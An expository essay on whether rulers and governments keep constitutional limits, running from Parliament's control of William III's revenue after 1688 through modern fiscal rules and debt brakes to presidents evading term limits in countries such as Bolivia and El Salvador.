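North and Weingast also claimed that the revolution made private property safer in general. The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this by looking at the returns on land, houses and other assets that charities held between 1540 and 1837. If owners had feared confiscation before 1688, they would have demanded a higher return for the risk, and returns should have fallen afterward. Clark found no such fall, and concluded that private property had been secure since at least 1600.

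Cox objects that charities were probably low on a greedy king's list of targets. Still, he ends up fairly close to Clark, as do Pincus and Robinson. They all think 1688 did little to change the security of ordinary property. Cox thinks the commitments the Stuarts broke were mainly those to Parliament, and that they broke them to rule without it.

He does find a change in property that depended on a government grant, such as the right to build a toll road. A Stuart king could sell a rival charter, but after the revolution only Parliament could grant these rights. The economic historian Dan Bogart found that investment in roads and rivers averaged £5,000 a year from 1660 to 1688 and £11,600 a year from 1689 to 1749. Some of this increase may have come because Parliament met more often and approved more projects, not because investors' rights were safer.

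### Old rules and new habits

Pincus and Robinson argue that most of the supposedly new rules were old. A fourteenth-century statute had already called for a Parliament every year, while the Declaration of Rights of 1689 asked only for frequent ones. Parliament had abolished the Star Chamber, a court that kings had used to override the ordinary courts, in 1641, and had set up bodies to examine public accounts in 1644 and 1667. Kings also already knew that they could lose their thrones, since James II's father had been executed.

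They agree, however, that political practice changed a great deal. From 1689 Parliament met every year. Its sessions lasted almost twice as long as before and produced more than twice as many statutes. William also gave up the hearth tax, which had brought James £200,000 a year, although nothing in the settlement required him to.

Pincus and Robinson attribute this to a shift of power towards Parliament and the strength of the Whigs within it. William's main aim was to contain Louis XIV of France, and only the Whigs were willing to pay for a war on the scale he wanted. War alone would not have made the Crown give up power, because Louis fought the same wars without giving up much authority. They admit that historians still need to work out what kept the new arrangement in place.

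This account gives some support to de Jasay's view that constitutions result from how power is already distributed. But it is also consistent with the view that limits last when someone can punish a breach, as Parliament could by refusing William the money he needed.

### Putting the king on a short leash

Cox thinks both sides of this debate overlooked the most important rule, the time limit on taxes. Parliament had granted Charles II and James II the customs duties for life. It granted them to William for six months, then another six months, then one, four and five years. Each time a grant was about to expire, he had to bargain with Parliament again.

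To measure the difference, Cox calculates how much of a king's yearly revenue Parliament could threaten to end, after discounting for the delay:

T(1 + r)^−n ÷ (P + T)

T is the yearly revenue that Parliament could end, P is the king's permanent revenue, n is the number of years before Parliament could act, and r is the rate at which the king discounts the future.

William and Mary received about £2,897,777 a year. Cox counts £691,836 of this as permanent, which leaves £2,205,941 that Parliament could end. With a one-year limit and a discount rate of 10 per cent, the threatened revenue is worth £2,205,941 ÷ 1.1, or about £2,005,000, which is 69 per cent of their income. The figure for James II is only 7 per cent, because he had most of his revenue for life and the rest came from duties that ran for five or eight years.

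The estimate for William and Mary is probably too low. They had almost no permanent revenue in their first two years, and the first limits on the customs were shorter than a year.

A short time limit can also restrain a king who is fighting for survival and cares little about his reputation. The table shows what £100 of future revenue is worth today to kings with different degrees of patience.

| King's discount rate | £100 due in one year | £100 due in eight years |
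| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | £91 | £47 |
| 20% | £83 | £23 |
| 50% | £67 | £4 |

Even a desperate king has to take a one-year limit on a tax seriously, though he can almost ignore a threat to end it in eight years.

The formula measures what Parliament could do, but Parliament might not have dared to do it. Cutting off money while English troops were in the field could have lost the war. Cox argues that Parliament found a milder punishment. Members came to insist that the king act only on ministers' advice, and they could force out a minister by threatening to withhold money. They rarely had to carry out the threat.

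He thinks this mattered far more than the threat of deposing the king, which North and Weingast stressed. If he is right, de Jasay was wrong to consider only who commanded the soldiers and ignore who paid them.

Parliament took control of borrowing as well. In the last years of Charles II's reign, it authorised loans worth about 5 per cent of the Crown's income each year, and the figure was similar under James. Under William and Mary, it was at first about 75 per cent. The war explains part of the increase, but the figure was still 46 per cent in 1699 and 1700, after the war ended. The king could no longer get around a limit on taxes by borrowing on his own, as Charles II had done.

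### Why Parliament usually paid the lenders

Most members of Parliament were landowners, who stood to gain from a default. Stasavage attributes their restraint to party politics. Financiers held only 10 to 15 per cent of the seats in the Commons, but they belonged to the Whig coalition, and Whig landowners needed their votes on religion, foreign policy and the succession to the throne. When the Whigs controlled the Commons between 1708 and 1710, they raised the land tax even though most of them owned land.

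In 1710 their rivals, the Tories, won a landslide. The constitution that was supposed to have made the government trustworthy was still in place, but Bank of England shares fell by 20 per cent between July, around the time a Tory ministry took office, and the start of November. The government had to pay more for long-term loans, and in 1711 it made holders of short-term navy debts exchange them for shares in the new South Sea Company.

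Stasavage estimates that interest rates on loans between 1690 and 1730 were about two percentage points lower when the Whigs controlled both houses than when the Tories did. The estimate is rough because he had few loans to compare and the Whigs returned in 1715, soon after a long war had ended. But England had already been at war for eight years when rates rose in 1710, so the war doesn't obviously explain that rise. Stasavage seems right that a lender should ask who holds a veto as well as how many vetoes there are.

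### Higher taxes and a powerful Parliament

Between 1665 and 1685, tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year. They had more than doubled by 1695 and tripled by 1700. The limited Crown therefore took much more from its subjects than the Stuarts had.

Cox explains that Parliament had been reluctant to grant taxes because it distrusted the king's use of them. Once it could specify what the money was for, check the accounts and end the grant, it was willing to give more. Brennan and Buchanan wanted a constitution to keep revenue down by restricting what a government could tax. The English limits restricted who controlled the money, and they increased revenue.

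It is harder to say whether the taxpayers gained. During the war of the 1690s, England kept an average of more than 115,000 men in arms, and military spending took about 74 per cent of the budget. Excise taxes and import duties paid for many of the loans, so part of the burden fell on labourers, who had no representation in Parliament. Clark thinks the revolution initially slowed economic growth because taxes rose.

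The settlement also limited Parliament much less than it limited the king. North and Weingast accept that Parliament's motives were no nobler than the king's. They argue that Parliament behaved better because new spending needed the agreement of the king, the Commons and the Lords, because the courts were independent, and because the merchants who supported the Whigs disliked government interference. But they concede that the settlement's designers worried far more about the Crown than about Parliament. The Crown's check on Parliament weakened as the Crown lost power later in the eighteenth century.

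Pincus and Robinson doubt that there was a balance of power even at the start. They describe a sovereign Parliament under Whigs who wanted a large and active state. In 1701, for example, Parliament passed an act to protect English textile makers from foreign competition.

Parliament could also change the rules that limited it. In 1694 it passed an act requiring an election at least every three years. In 1716 a Whig majority extended the limit to seven years and applied the change to the Parliament then sitting, so members elected for three years gave themselves four more. They needed the consent of the Lords and the king, and got it. The episode fits Hobbes's argument that a sovereign can release itself from its own laws.

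Parliament still had to face voters eventually, and it needed lenders for the next war. Both restrained it, but they mainly protected people who could vote or lend money. Charles II had stopped paying his bankers in 1672, and Parliament may have cut the interest on that old debt in 1701 partly because it no longer needed anything from them.

### Can one country carry the theory?

The revolution gave England a stronger Parliament, a Dutch king and a long war at about the same time, when the economy was already growing. No experiment can separate the effects of these changes. North and Weingast admit that England's common law and older property rights might eventually have forced the Stuarts to govern responsibly.

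Comparisons with other countries also raise a difficulty for their theory. In the early 1690s the English Crown paid 10 per cent on short-term loans, according to the historian Stephan Epstein. The Dutch Republic could borrow long-term at 3 to 3.75 per cent, which fits the theory, but France could do so at 5 per cent under an absolute king.

Cox suggests that lenders care whether a borrower can raise new taxes if the old ones fall short. Several absolute kings on the continent could do this on their own authority, and the Dutch could do it through their assemblies. A Stuart king needed Parliament, and the two were usually quarrelling. On this view, a partly limited king may be a worse borrower than either an absolute one or one who has come to terms with his parliament. But kings who could raise taxes did not always use them to pay their debts. The French government defaulted in 1715, 1759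 and 1770.

A French assembly might not have helped. In 1715 the duc de Saint-Simon, who wanted to call one, expected it to choose default. Most of its members would come from the provinces, while the king's creditors were mainly financiers in Paris, so he thought the members would rather ruin the creditors than pay higher taxes. Stasavage contrasts these creditors with England's, who had a national party to join.

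Larger comparisons give the theory more support. The economist Mark Dincecco found that, between 1650 and 1913, major European states with centralised tax systems and parliamentary control of the budget collected more revenue than fragmented, absolutist ones. England's rise in tax receipts in the 1690s was therefore part of a wider pattern. Stasavage later found that, between 1274 and 1785, European city-states usually gained access to long-term credit earlier than large kingdoms and paid less for it. Merchants who lent to these cities often helped govern them, and could meet frequently enough to monitor spending.

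These studies make it less likely that England was a fluke, but they cannot fully separate cause from effect, because rich trading societies may be better at creating strong assemblies and also find it easier to pay taxes and debts. The city-states fit Stasavage's version of the theory better than the original, since their lenders were safe largely because they held power themselves.

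## Do modern governments keep their own tax and budget limits?

The English settlement gave Parliament control over the king's money but left Parliament free to tax and borrow. In many democracies today the governing party also controls the legislature, so it can usually get consent for a new tax or loan. Many countries have therefore adopted numerical limits that apply to the legislature as well.

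A fiscal rule is a standing numerical limit on a government's deficit, debt, spending or revenue, and most of these rules do not limit taxes. The deficit is the amount by which a year's spending exceeds revenue, and the debt is what the government still owes from past borrowing. Suppose a government raises £100 billion, spends £105 billion and has promised a deficit of no more than £3 billion. It can keep its promise by either cutting spending or raising taxes by £2 billion. A deficit limit therefore does not protect taxpayers from a government that wants to tax and spend more, while a government bound only by a tax limit can still borrow.

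Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), report in *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* that at least 100 countries have debt limits and a similar number have deficit limits. Far fewer have revenue rules, and some of these set minimums. Members of the West African monetary union, for instance, use minimums to push themselves to collect more tax.

### Three limits on taxes

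Switzerland's constitution caps the federal income tax at 11.5 per cent and the federal tax on company profits at 8.5 per cent. It also caps the standard rate of value added tax (VAT), a tax on sales, at 6.5 per cent plus some additions for purposes such as pensions and railways. De Jasay, who believed in 2008 that no constitution in force limited taxation, had overlooked these caps. California's Proposition 13 and Colorado's Taxpayer's Bill of Rights are well-known limits in American state constitutions.

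| Limit | Who imposed it | Who can lift it | What governments did instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss federal tax caps | Voters and cantons (the Swiss states) | Voters and cantons | Asked voters for extra VAT |
| Proposition 13 (1978) | California's voters | California's voters | Charged fees, billed developers and created special tax districts |
| Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (1992) | Colorado's voters | Colorado's voters | Charged fees, set up exempt "enterprises" and asked voters to give up refunds |

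The Swiss caps seem to matter in practice, since the federal tax on the highest incomes is exactly at the cap of 11.5 per cent. Swiss voters also rejected VAT in 1977, 1979 and 1991 before accepting it in 1993.

The federal government's right to levy income tax and VAT even has an expiry date. In 2018 voters extended it from the end of 2020 to the end of 2035. This resembles the short grants that Parliament made to William III, but the threat of non-renewal is much weaker. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, £100 of revenue due in 15 years is worth only about £24 today. The two taxes also bring in well over half of federal revenue, so voters could not let them lapse without shutting down much of the government.

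The caps do not apply to the cantons and municipalities, which collect most of the country's income tax. A high earner in Geneva can pay more than 40 per cent in all. His main protection against Geneva's power to tax is that he can vote there or move to a canton with lower taxes.

Proposition 13 limits the property tax to 1 per cent of a property's assessed value, which can rise by no more than 2 per cent a year until the owner sells. Someone who bought a house for $100,000 pays $1,000 a year at first and at most about $1,800 after 30 years. If the house then sells for $800,000, the buyer will pay $8,000 a year at first. The measure also requires a two-thirds vote of the legislature to raise state taxes, and a two-thirds vote of local voters for local taxes earmarked for a particular purpose.

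Revenue from the property tax fell by more than half. Local governments turned to other charges, such as fees on developers for each new house. A 1982 law let them create districts that levy a special tax to pay for roads and schools. The tax needs a two-thirds vote, but if nobody lives in the district yet, the landowners vote. The developer may be the only landowner, and the people who later buy the houses pay the tax.

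Californians responded by adding limits. In 1996 they required a vote on almost all local taxes, and in 2010 they reclassified many fees as taxes. In 2020 they narrowly rejected a plan to tax most large business properties at their market value. The original cap has held for more than four decades, although voters had to act repeatedly to stop governments from getting around it.

Colorado's limit applies to revenue as well as tax rates. Voters must approve any new tax or rate increase. State revenue covered by the limit may grow no faster than inflation plus population growth, and the state must refund any excess unless voters let it keep the money.

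The original version also made each year's revenue the starting point for the next year's limit. If revenue fell from $10 billion to $9 billion in a recession and the limit then allowed growth of 4 per cent, the state could keep only $9.36 billion the next year, even if revenue had recovered to $10.4 billion. In 2005 voters suspended the refunds for five years and ended the rule that let a fall in revenue lower later limits.

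Colorado's legislators also moved activities into enterprises, which are government businesses funded mainly by fees that do not count towards the limit. In 2017, for example, they moved a large fee on hospitals into one. In 2020, voters decided that the biggest new enterprises would need voter approval too.

None of these legislatures can lift its cap alone, which is probably much of the reason the caps have lasted. But a majority of California voters can repeal Proposition 13, so it restrains politicians far more than it restrains the voters who imposed it. California and Colorado are also subject to a federal government, and neither could use force to defy the courts for long. Switzerland has no government above it, so it is the better answer to de Jasay.

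### How often governments exceed their limits

By the end of 2024, 122 economies had at least one fiscal rule, more than twice as many as in 2000. Alonso and colleagues found that, between 2004 and 2024, countries exceeded their deficit limits 47 per cent of the time and their debt limits 44 per cent of the time.

A government can exceed its limits without breaking the law, because many rules have an escape clause that lets it suspend the limit in an emergency, and some limits apply only from a future date. More than 80 per cent of countries with deficit limits exceeded them in 2020, when the pandemic struck, and many had suspended their rules. Breaches were also common before the pandemic, when about 20 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging ones were exceeding their deficit limits, and about 60 per cent of advanced economies and 40 per cent of emerging ones were exceeding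 their debt limits.

Breaches also last a long time. A typical country over its deficit limit exceeds it by about 1.9 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP). Alonso and colleagues estimate that 58 per cent of the gap remains from one year to the next, so a gap of 1.9 points shrinks to 1.1 after one year and 0.2 after four. For debt, they estimate that 87 per cent remains each year, which leaves about a quarter of the gap after ten years.

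These figures are worse than they look because they measure how fast a country returns to its own average, not to its limit. On this estimate, a government that usually exceeds its limit by one point will return to exceeding it by one point.

Governments can also change the limit. Over two thirds of the countries with fiscal rules revised them between 2020 and 2024, and nearly half loosened their targets. Costa Rica excluded some bodies or kinds of spending from its rules. The Eastern Caribbean Currency Union gave its members five more years to cut their debt to 60 per cent of GDP. The West African monetary union suspended its rules in April 2020. The pact that contained them later expired, and the union's members have not formally reinstated them. Nigeria revised its targets so often that the IMF economists stopped counting them as rules.

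Revising a rule may be sensible, because many early rules left governments too little room to help people in a recession, and obeying them could have made the recession worse. But lenders and voters cannot easily tell whether a government is correcting a bad rule or changing a good one because it is inconvenient, especially if the government has just missed its target.

### When the judges may be next

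The European Union (EU) tried to solve this problem by having governments judge each other. Its Stability and Growth Pact, adopted in 1997, requires members to keep their deficits within 3 per cent of GDP and their debts below 60 per cent or falling towards that level fast enough. Later reforms added rules for spending growth and the structural balance, the budget balance adjusted for booms and recessions. The European Commission monitors members, but the Council, made up of ministers from the member governments, decides whether to act against them.

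The European Fiscal Board's *Compliance Tracker* compares members' figures with these rules for every year from 1998 to 2025 and ignores most legal exceptions. Between 1998 and 2021, members met the rules slightly more than half the time. Sweden, Denmark, Estonia, Finland and Ireland met them about two thirds of the time or more, while Portugal, Greece, Italy and France met them a third of the time or less. Countries with debts above 90 per cent of GDP met the rules 33 per cent of the time on average, compared with 67 per cent for countries with debts below 60 per cent.

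EU members met the deficit and debt rules more often than the structural and spending rules, mainly because a booming economy raises tax revenue without any effort by the government. In 2007 more than 80 per cent met both the deficit and debt rules. Far fewer met the structural rule, which would have required them to save some of the extra revenue, and the financial crisis began the next year. After the EU decided in 2011 to tolerate misses of up to 0.5 per cent of GDP on the structural and spending rules, the average miss moved towards 0.5 per cent.

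The Council has been reluctant to punish any country. In November 2003 it refused to take the next step against France and Germany, and in 2005 the EU made the rules more flexible. In 2016 the Council agreed that Spain and Portugal had done too little about their deficits, but set their fines at zero. The European Commission (2026) lists nine countries under the excessive deficit procedure by June 2025, including France, Italy and Poland. Romania had been under it since April 2020.

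A minister in the Council who votes to punish France today may want France's vote when his own country exceeds the limit. The fear of being next therefore discourages ministers from punishing a breach, whereas in Weingast's game it gives people a reason to punish one.

The European Fiscal Board, an advisory body, has also complained that the Commission relaxed its surveillance in 2024, while the EU was moving to new rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Fiscal Board criticises surveillance vacuum in transition phase*. The Board's *The implementation of national medium-term fiscal structural plans* (2026) called for rigorous enforcement of the new rules.

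### Would they have borrowed more without the rules?

A country that meets its deficit limit might have run a small deficit anyway. Suppose ten thrifty countries run deficits of 1 per cent of GDP and ten others run deficits of 4 per cent. Eight of the thrifty countries and two of the others adopt a fiscal rule, which has no effect on their deficits. Countries with the rule average 1.6 per cent and those without it average 3.4 per cent, so the rule appears to have cut deficits by more than half.

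Economists call this problem endogeneity, because the choice to adopt a rule depends on the same attitudes that affect the deficit. Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter (2018), in *Do Fiscal Rules Constrain Fiscal Policy?*, combined 30 studies to see how much it mattered. Before any correction for bias, the studies suggested that rules restrain budgets. But those that ignored endogeneity gave biased results, and studies that found an effect seemed more likely to be published. The effect was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for either bias, so these studies leave open whether rules restrain budgets.

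A change in Italian law provides a better test. In 1999 the national government imposed fiscal rules on all municipalities, and in 2001 it relaxed them for those with fewer than 5,000 people. A town of 4,900 should otherwise be much like a town of 5,100. Mayors' salaries also rise at 5,000 people, but they did before 2001 too. Grembi, Nannicini and Troiano (2016) therefore measured how the gap between towns just below and just above 5,000 people changed after 2001. Towns exempt from the rules ran larger deficits and charged lower taxes.

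This is good evidence that a fiscal rule can restrain a government, and that it may do so partly by making taxpayers pay more. The effect was larger where the mayor could stand for re-election. Italian mayors who could stand again borrowed more once the law allowed it, whereas Brazilian mayors who could stand again stole less. Voters dislike theft, but they may like a mayor who borrows to keep their taxes down.

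The national government could penalise the Italian towns, but countries usually have no such authority above them. In *Do Binding Fiscal Rules Enhance Fiscal Stability?*, López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou (2024) studied the effects of fiscal rules in the 27 EU members. To isolate compliance that was unrelated to a country's own budget, they predicted each country's compliance from that of similar neighbouring countries. Meeting the deficit rule improved a country's budget, but meeting the other rules as well brought no further improvement, nor did putting a balanced-budget rule in the constitution.

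Neighbours often go through the same booms and recessions, so their compliance may not be a reliable test. The finding about constitutions also rests on only four countries that changed theirs during the period: Austria, Denmark, Italy and Spain. The finding gives reason to doubt that a constitution alone protects a rule, but it provides little evidence about Switzerland, where voters must approve any change.

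A rule may also have some effect on governments that break it. *National numerical fiscal rules* (Reuter, 2015) studied 23 rules in 11 EU countries between 1994 and 2012. Governments often missed their limits but tended to move back towards them in the years that followed. A deficit limit of 3 per cent could therefore be useful even if a government usually runs a deficit of 3.5 per cent, provided it would otherwise run one of 5 per cent.

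A government can obey a deficit rule and still build up a large debt. If it runs a deficit of 3 per cent of GDP every year and the economy grows by 5 per cent a year, including inflation, its debt settles at about 60 per cent of GDP (3 ÷ 0.05). If growth slows to 3 per cent, the same deficit eventually raises the debt to about 100 per cent. Europe's limits of 3 per cent for deficits and 60 per cent for debt were consistent with each other when growth was near 5 per cent, but growth later slowed.

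Whether debt grows faster than the economy also depends on interest rates. The yearly change in debt as a share of GDP is roughly

(r − g)d − p

where r is the interest rate, g is the growth rate, d is the existing debt and p is the budget surplus before interest payments. If debt is 100 per cent of GDP and the interest rate is one point above the growth rate, the government needs a surplus of 1 per cent to keep its debt steady. If the difference falls to half a point, it needs only half as much.

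Despite its title, *Rules Met, Goals Missed* (Valencia, Villca and colleagues, 2025) found that compliance usually helps with both parts of this sum. Governments that kept their rules responded more strongly when debt rose, and the gap between their interest and growth rates was smaller. The benefits were larger for countries with high debts. Like López-Villavicencio and Zoumenou, Valencia and colleagues relied on the behaviour of similar countries to separate cause from effect, so their conclusion has the same weakness. But it fits the older lesson from England that lenders care what a government does with its rules, not just whether it has them.

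### Two debt brakes

Germany and Switzerland both have a constitutional "debt brake". Germany's, adopted in 2009, limited the federal government's structural deficit to 0.35 per cent of GDP and allowed the states none. A two-thirds vote in each chamber of parliament can change it without a referendum.

For a time the debt brake seemed to work. Germany's public debt fell from just over 80 per cent of GDP in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, though low interest rates and strong tax revenues helped. During the pandemic parliament authorised emergency borrowing, and the government later tried to move €60 billion of the unused borrowing into a climate fund. Members of parliament from the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies sued, and in November 2023 the Constitutional Court enforced the brake by ruling against the government. The governing coalition broke up a year later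 in a dispute over the budget.

The Christian Democrats defended Germany's debt brake in their campaign for the February 2025 election, which they won. In March they agreed with the Social Democrats and the Greens to loosen it. The amendment exempts defence and some other security spending above 1 per cent of GDP, lets the states borrow a little, and allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate projects. The outgoing parliament voted on it because parties opposed to the deal would hold more than a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block a constitutional amendment.

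Nobody broke the law, and Germany's leaders had a serious reason to spend more on defence, since Russia was at war with Ukraine and they had begun to doubt American protection. Madison had expected written rules to give way in this kind of emergency. The bargaining looked a little like de Jasay's story of the blocking minority, since the Greens secured €100 billion for climate spending in return for their votes. But the cost fell largely on future taxpayers, who had no vote, rather than on a rich minority.

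About 85 per cent of Swiss voters approved the country's debt brake in 2001, and it took effect in 2003. It caps federal spending at expected revenue multiplied by the ratio of normal to actual output. If the government expects 80 billion francs of revenue, it may spend about 81.6 billion when output is 2 per cent below normal, but only about 78.4 billion when output is 2 per cent above. The government records any overspending in a special account and has to make up for it in later years.

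The Swiss government could raise its spending ceiling by raising taxes, but the constitution's tax caps limit how far it can go without another referendum. The Swiss system therefore restricts tax-funded spending growth in a way that an ordinary deficit rule does not. Federal debt fell from about 130 billion francs in 2005 to 97 billion in 2019.

The Swiss brake also has an emergency exception, and the government borrowed heavily under it during the pandemic. The law gave the government six years to make up for such spending, but parliament extended the deadline to 2035. Parliament can loosen the detailed rules in this way, though citizens can force a referendum on such changes by collecting 50,000 signatures. In 2024 the upper house rejected a plan to exempt 15 billion francs of army spending and aid for Ukraine from the brake.

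Switzerland also faced less pressure than Germany, because it started with less debt and belonged to no military alliance that it had to arm for. We cannot be sure that its debt brake would survive a similar shock. Still, German party leaders needed only each other's agreement to change theirs, while the Swiss would have had to persuade a majority of voters and a majority of cantons.

### Exits, corrections and watchdogs

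A government that suspends a rule in an emergency may have little reason to restore it. *Fiscal Guardrails against High Debt and Looming Spending Pressures* (Acalin, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) found that many escape clauses specify what can trigger them but not how long they last. Switzerland did set a deadline, though a late one. Governments have often extended suspensions for three or four years, even after the emergency had passed.

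Some countries also decide in advance what will happen after a breach, for instance by requiring a plan of spending cuts within a set time. About a third of countries with rules now have such a correction mechanism, according to the IMF, up from 4 per cent in 2000. The IMF's *Fiscal Rules Foster Stability as Spending Pressures Grow* (2025) describes six countries with well-designed mechanisms: Armenia, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Poland and Slovakia. Their borrowing costs fell by about 0.75 percentage points within a year, compared with similar economies.

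That is a substantial saving, but it reflects what lenders expected more than what governments did. Armenia and Costa Rica have since excluded some items from their rules, and the EU placed Poland and Slovakia under its deficit procedure in July 2024. In *Enforcement of EU Fiscal Rules*, Larch, Jankovics and Busse studied the 22 EU countries that agreed in 2012 to adopt automatic corrections. They found better compliance where the mechanism was better designed, but also where the government was generally more efficient, so good design may partly be a sign of good administration.

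Fewer than half of the countries with fiscal rules have an independent fiscal council, a body of experts that checks the government's forecasts and reports breaches. Countries with more independent councils tend to have smaller deficits and comply more often. In the EU, countries whose councils predate 2011 scored about 20 percentage points higher on compliance than those that set one up later. But thrifty countries may be more willing to create a council, so the councils themselves may not explain the difference. The older studies of fiscal rules have the same weakness.

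A fiscal council cannot fine a government or refuse it money. It depends on voters, courts or lenders to act on its reports. Lenders had little reason to do so before the pandemic, when interest rates were so low that many governments exceeded their limits for years and still borrowed cheaply.

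## Do rulers obey term limits and constitutional rights?

A presidential term limit is much easier to check than a fiscal rule. Governments can argue for months over whether a deficit breaks a fiscal rule, because the answer depends on forecasts and exceptions. But if a constitution allows two five-year terms, everyone knows when the president should leave. Many presidents would also gain a great deal by staying.

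Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, studied what presidents did when they reached their term limits, which happened 234 times in 106 countries between 2000 and August 2018. The researchers counted 60 attempts to get around the limit, 40 of which succeeded. Those 60 attempts are about a quarter of the cases, though the researchers call it a third. They put the share at about half outside the strongest democracies.

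### Staying in office by legal means

All of these presidents used a legal procedure, or at least claimed to, rather than ignoring the constitution outright. The table sorts their attempts by main method.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Ask a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
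| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Vladimir Putin got around Russia's term limit by using a successor. When his second term ended in 2008, his ally Dmitry Medvedev became president, and Putin governed as prime minister until he could return to the presidency in 2012. In Nicaragua, Daniel Ortega went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 2009 that the term limit violated his right to take part in politics on equal terms and would cause his "political death".

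Constitutional amendments failed more often than most other methods of getting around term limits, since they usually need a large majority in parliament, a referendum or both. All 16 presidents who tried to abolish their limits by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for one more term failed. This is probably because presidents who are sure of winning ask for abolition, rather than because a smaller request makes failure more likely.

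Even very powerful rulers amend term limits rather than ignore them. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause in its constitution and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying president beyond ten years, the legislature first removed the term limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 members in favour. Versteeg and colleagues think rulers treat term limits differently because a president who overstays a clear limit gives his opponents an obvious breach to rally against.

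### What stopped the failures

In Burkina Faso, Blaise Compaoré had held power for 27 years when he sought another term in 2014. He seemed to have enough votes in parliament to allow it, but several prominent allies had left to form an opposition party. Tens of thousands of people protested, and some of them burned down the parliament building. The army then forced him to resign.

Presidents like Compaoré may misjudge their support because people who fear punishment pretend to support them. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification. It also hides opponents from each other, so even a small protest can grow quickly once people see how many others agree with them.

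Popular resistance stopped 12 of the 15 failed amendments. In Zambia and Nigeria, the president's own party turned against him. Parties often have members waiting for their own turn in office, so this looks like Madison's idea of ambition counteracting ambition.

A court stopped only one amendment, in Colombia. Álvaro Uribe had already won a second term by amending the constitution and wanted a third. In 2010 the Constitutional Court struck down the referendum that would have allowed it. Uribe was very popular, but he stepped down, and his former defence minister won the election. Niger's Constitutional Court had also ruled against President Mamadou Tandja's referendum in 2009, but he replaced the judges, ruled by decree and held the vote. The army removed him in February 2010. Courts more often helped presidents stay in office, and played some part in 30 per cent of the successful attempts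 to do so.

We can't infer from these figures how likely a typical president would be to succeed, because those who expect to fail seldom try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but knew it would never work, and Versteeg and colleagues do not count this as an attempt. Fear of resistance therefore probably explains some of the peaceful departures too, but nobody knows how many.

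Courts deserve some credit in a more recent case. In February 2024, Senegal's president, Macky Sall, postponed the election for his successor shortly before his final term was due to end. The Constitutional Council overruled him, and he left office after an election in March. He also had reason to take public anger seriously, because in 2012 the Council had let his predecessor, Abdoulaye Wade, run for a third term and voters had voted him out.

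### Bolivia and El Salvador

In Bolivia and El Salvador, courts removed term limits for presidents who controlled them, but only one of the presidents kept his job.

Bolivians narrowly voted in 2016 against letting Evo Morales run again. The next year the constitutional court abolished the presidential term limit. It held that term limits violated international human rights, and claimed that the constitution's drafters had not really wanted one, although they had put it in four articles as part of a compromise. Morales claimed victory in the October 2019 election, and his opponents accused him of fraud. After three weeks of protests the police mutinied, the head of the army suggested that he resign, and he did. In 2023 the constitutional court decided that the two-term limit applied after all.

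El Salvador's 1983 constitution had stronger protection. Olmedo (2025), in *From Term Limits to No Limits*, counts six articles against consecutive re-election. One stripped political rights from anyone who promoted it, another said that a breach of the rule "compels insurrection", and a third banned amendments to the rules on presidential succession.

Nayib Bukele became president of El Salvador in 2019. On 1 May 2021 the legislature, which his party controlled, dismissed all the judges of the constitutional court and appointed new ones the same day. In September the new judges ruled that the constitution's ban on consecutive terms applied to the previous president, not the sitting one. Bukele won again in February 2024 with 85 per cent of the vote, according to IntelliNews' *El Salvador removes presidential term limits as Bukele tightens grip on power* (2025).

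Bukele still could not run for a third consecutive term, and an amendment needed the approval of two successive legislatures. The outgoing legislature voted in April 2024 to let a single legislature amend the constitution, and the next one ratified the change in January 2025. On 31 July 2025 the legislature voted 57 to 3 to allow unlimited re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the second round of presidential elections. The process took less than four hours. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) reports that the legislature also cut his current term short so that he can stand under the new rules in 2027.

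Olmedo argues that the amendment was illegal, because the new procedure still prohibited changes to the rules on re-election. He seems to be right about the text, but the judges who could have ruled against the amendment had lost their jobs in 2021. Others who might have stopped Bukele had little wish to. His party held the legislature, and 67 per cent of Salvadorans said they had some or a lot of confidence in him. Some respondents may have been hiding their views, since 58 per cent also thought that people could suffer for criticising the government. The United States condemned the 2021 ruling but, according to unnamed officials, supported the 2025 amendment.

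Bolivia's 2016 referendum may help explain why Morales lost power and Bukele did not. Everyone who opposed another term for Morales learned from it that about half of voters agreed with them. Bukele's opponents had no such referendum, and his election results suggested that there were few of them.

Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins (2011), in *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits*, point out that a term limit also restricts voters, who might like to keep a popular president. The public is therefore least likely to defend the limit when the president is popular, which is when it matters most. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, suggest making presidents leave for a time but letting them return later, because they would then lose less by obeying. This is sensible, but El Salvador already had such a rule, and the chance to return after sitting out two terms did not persuade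 Bukele to leave.

### Washington's two departures

George Washington gave up power even though far fewer rules required him to. He commanded the American army during the War of Independence, and Congress owed his soldiers a lot of money. In March 1783, anonymous letters urged his officers to refuse to disband until Congress treated them fairly. Washington called a meeting and spoke against the plan, and the officers dropped it. He returned his commission to Congress that December.

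In March 1783, Congress had almost no money and no army other than Washington's, so it could have done little to stop him from seizing power. Keeping power would have been harder, because he would have had to govern thirteen states, each with its own militia, using soldiers he could not pay. By December most of those soldiers had gone home, so his conduct in March is better evidence of self-restraint than his more famous resignation in December. Even so, he seems to have wanted to return to his farm, and if he did not want to rule, refusing power was not self-restraint.

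In 1796 Washington announced that he would not seek a third term as president, and he left office the following March. He had twice won the vote of every elector and would probably have won again, but he was 64 and tired of attacks in the newspapers. The Constitution did not yet limit how many terms a president could serve, so his departure is little evidence of whether rules can bind a ruler.

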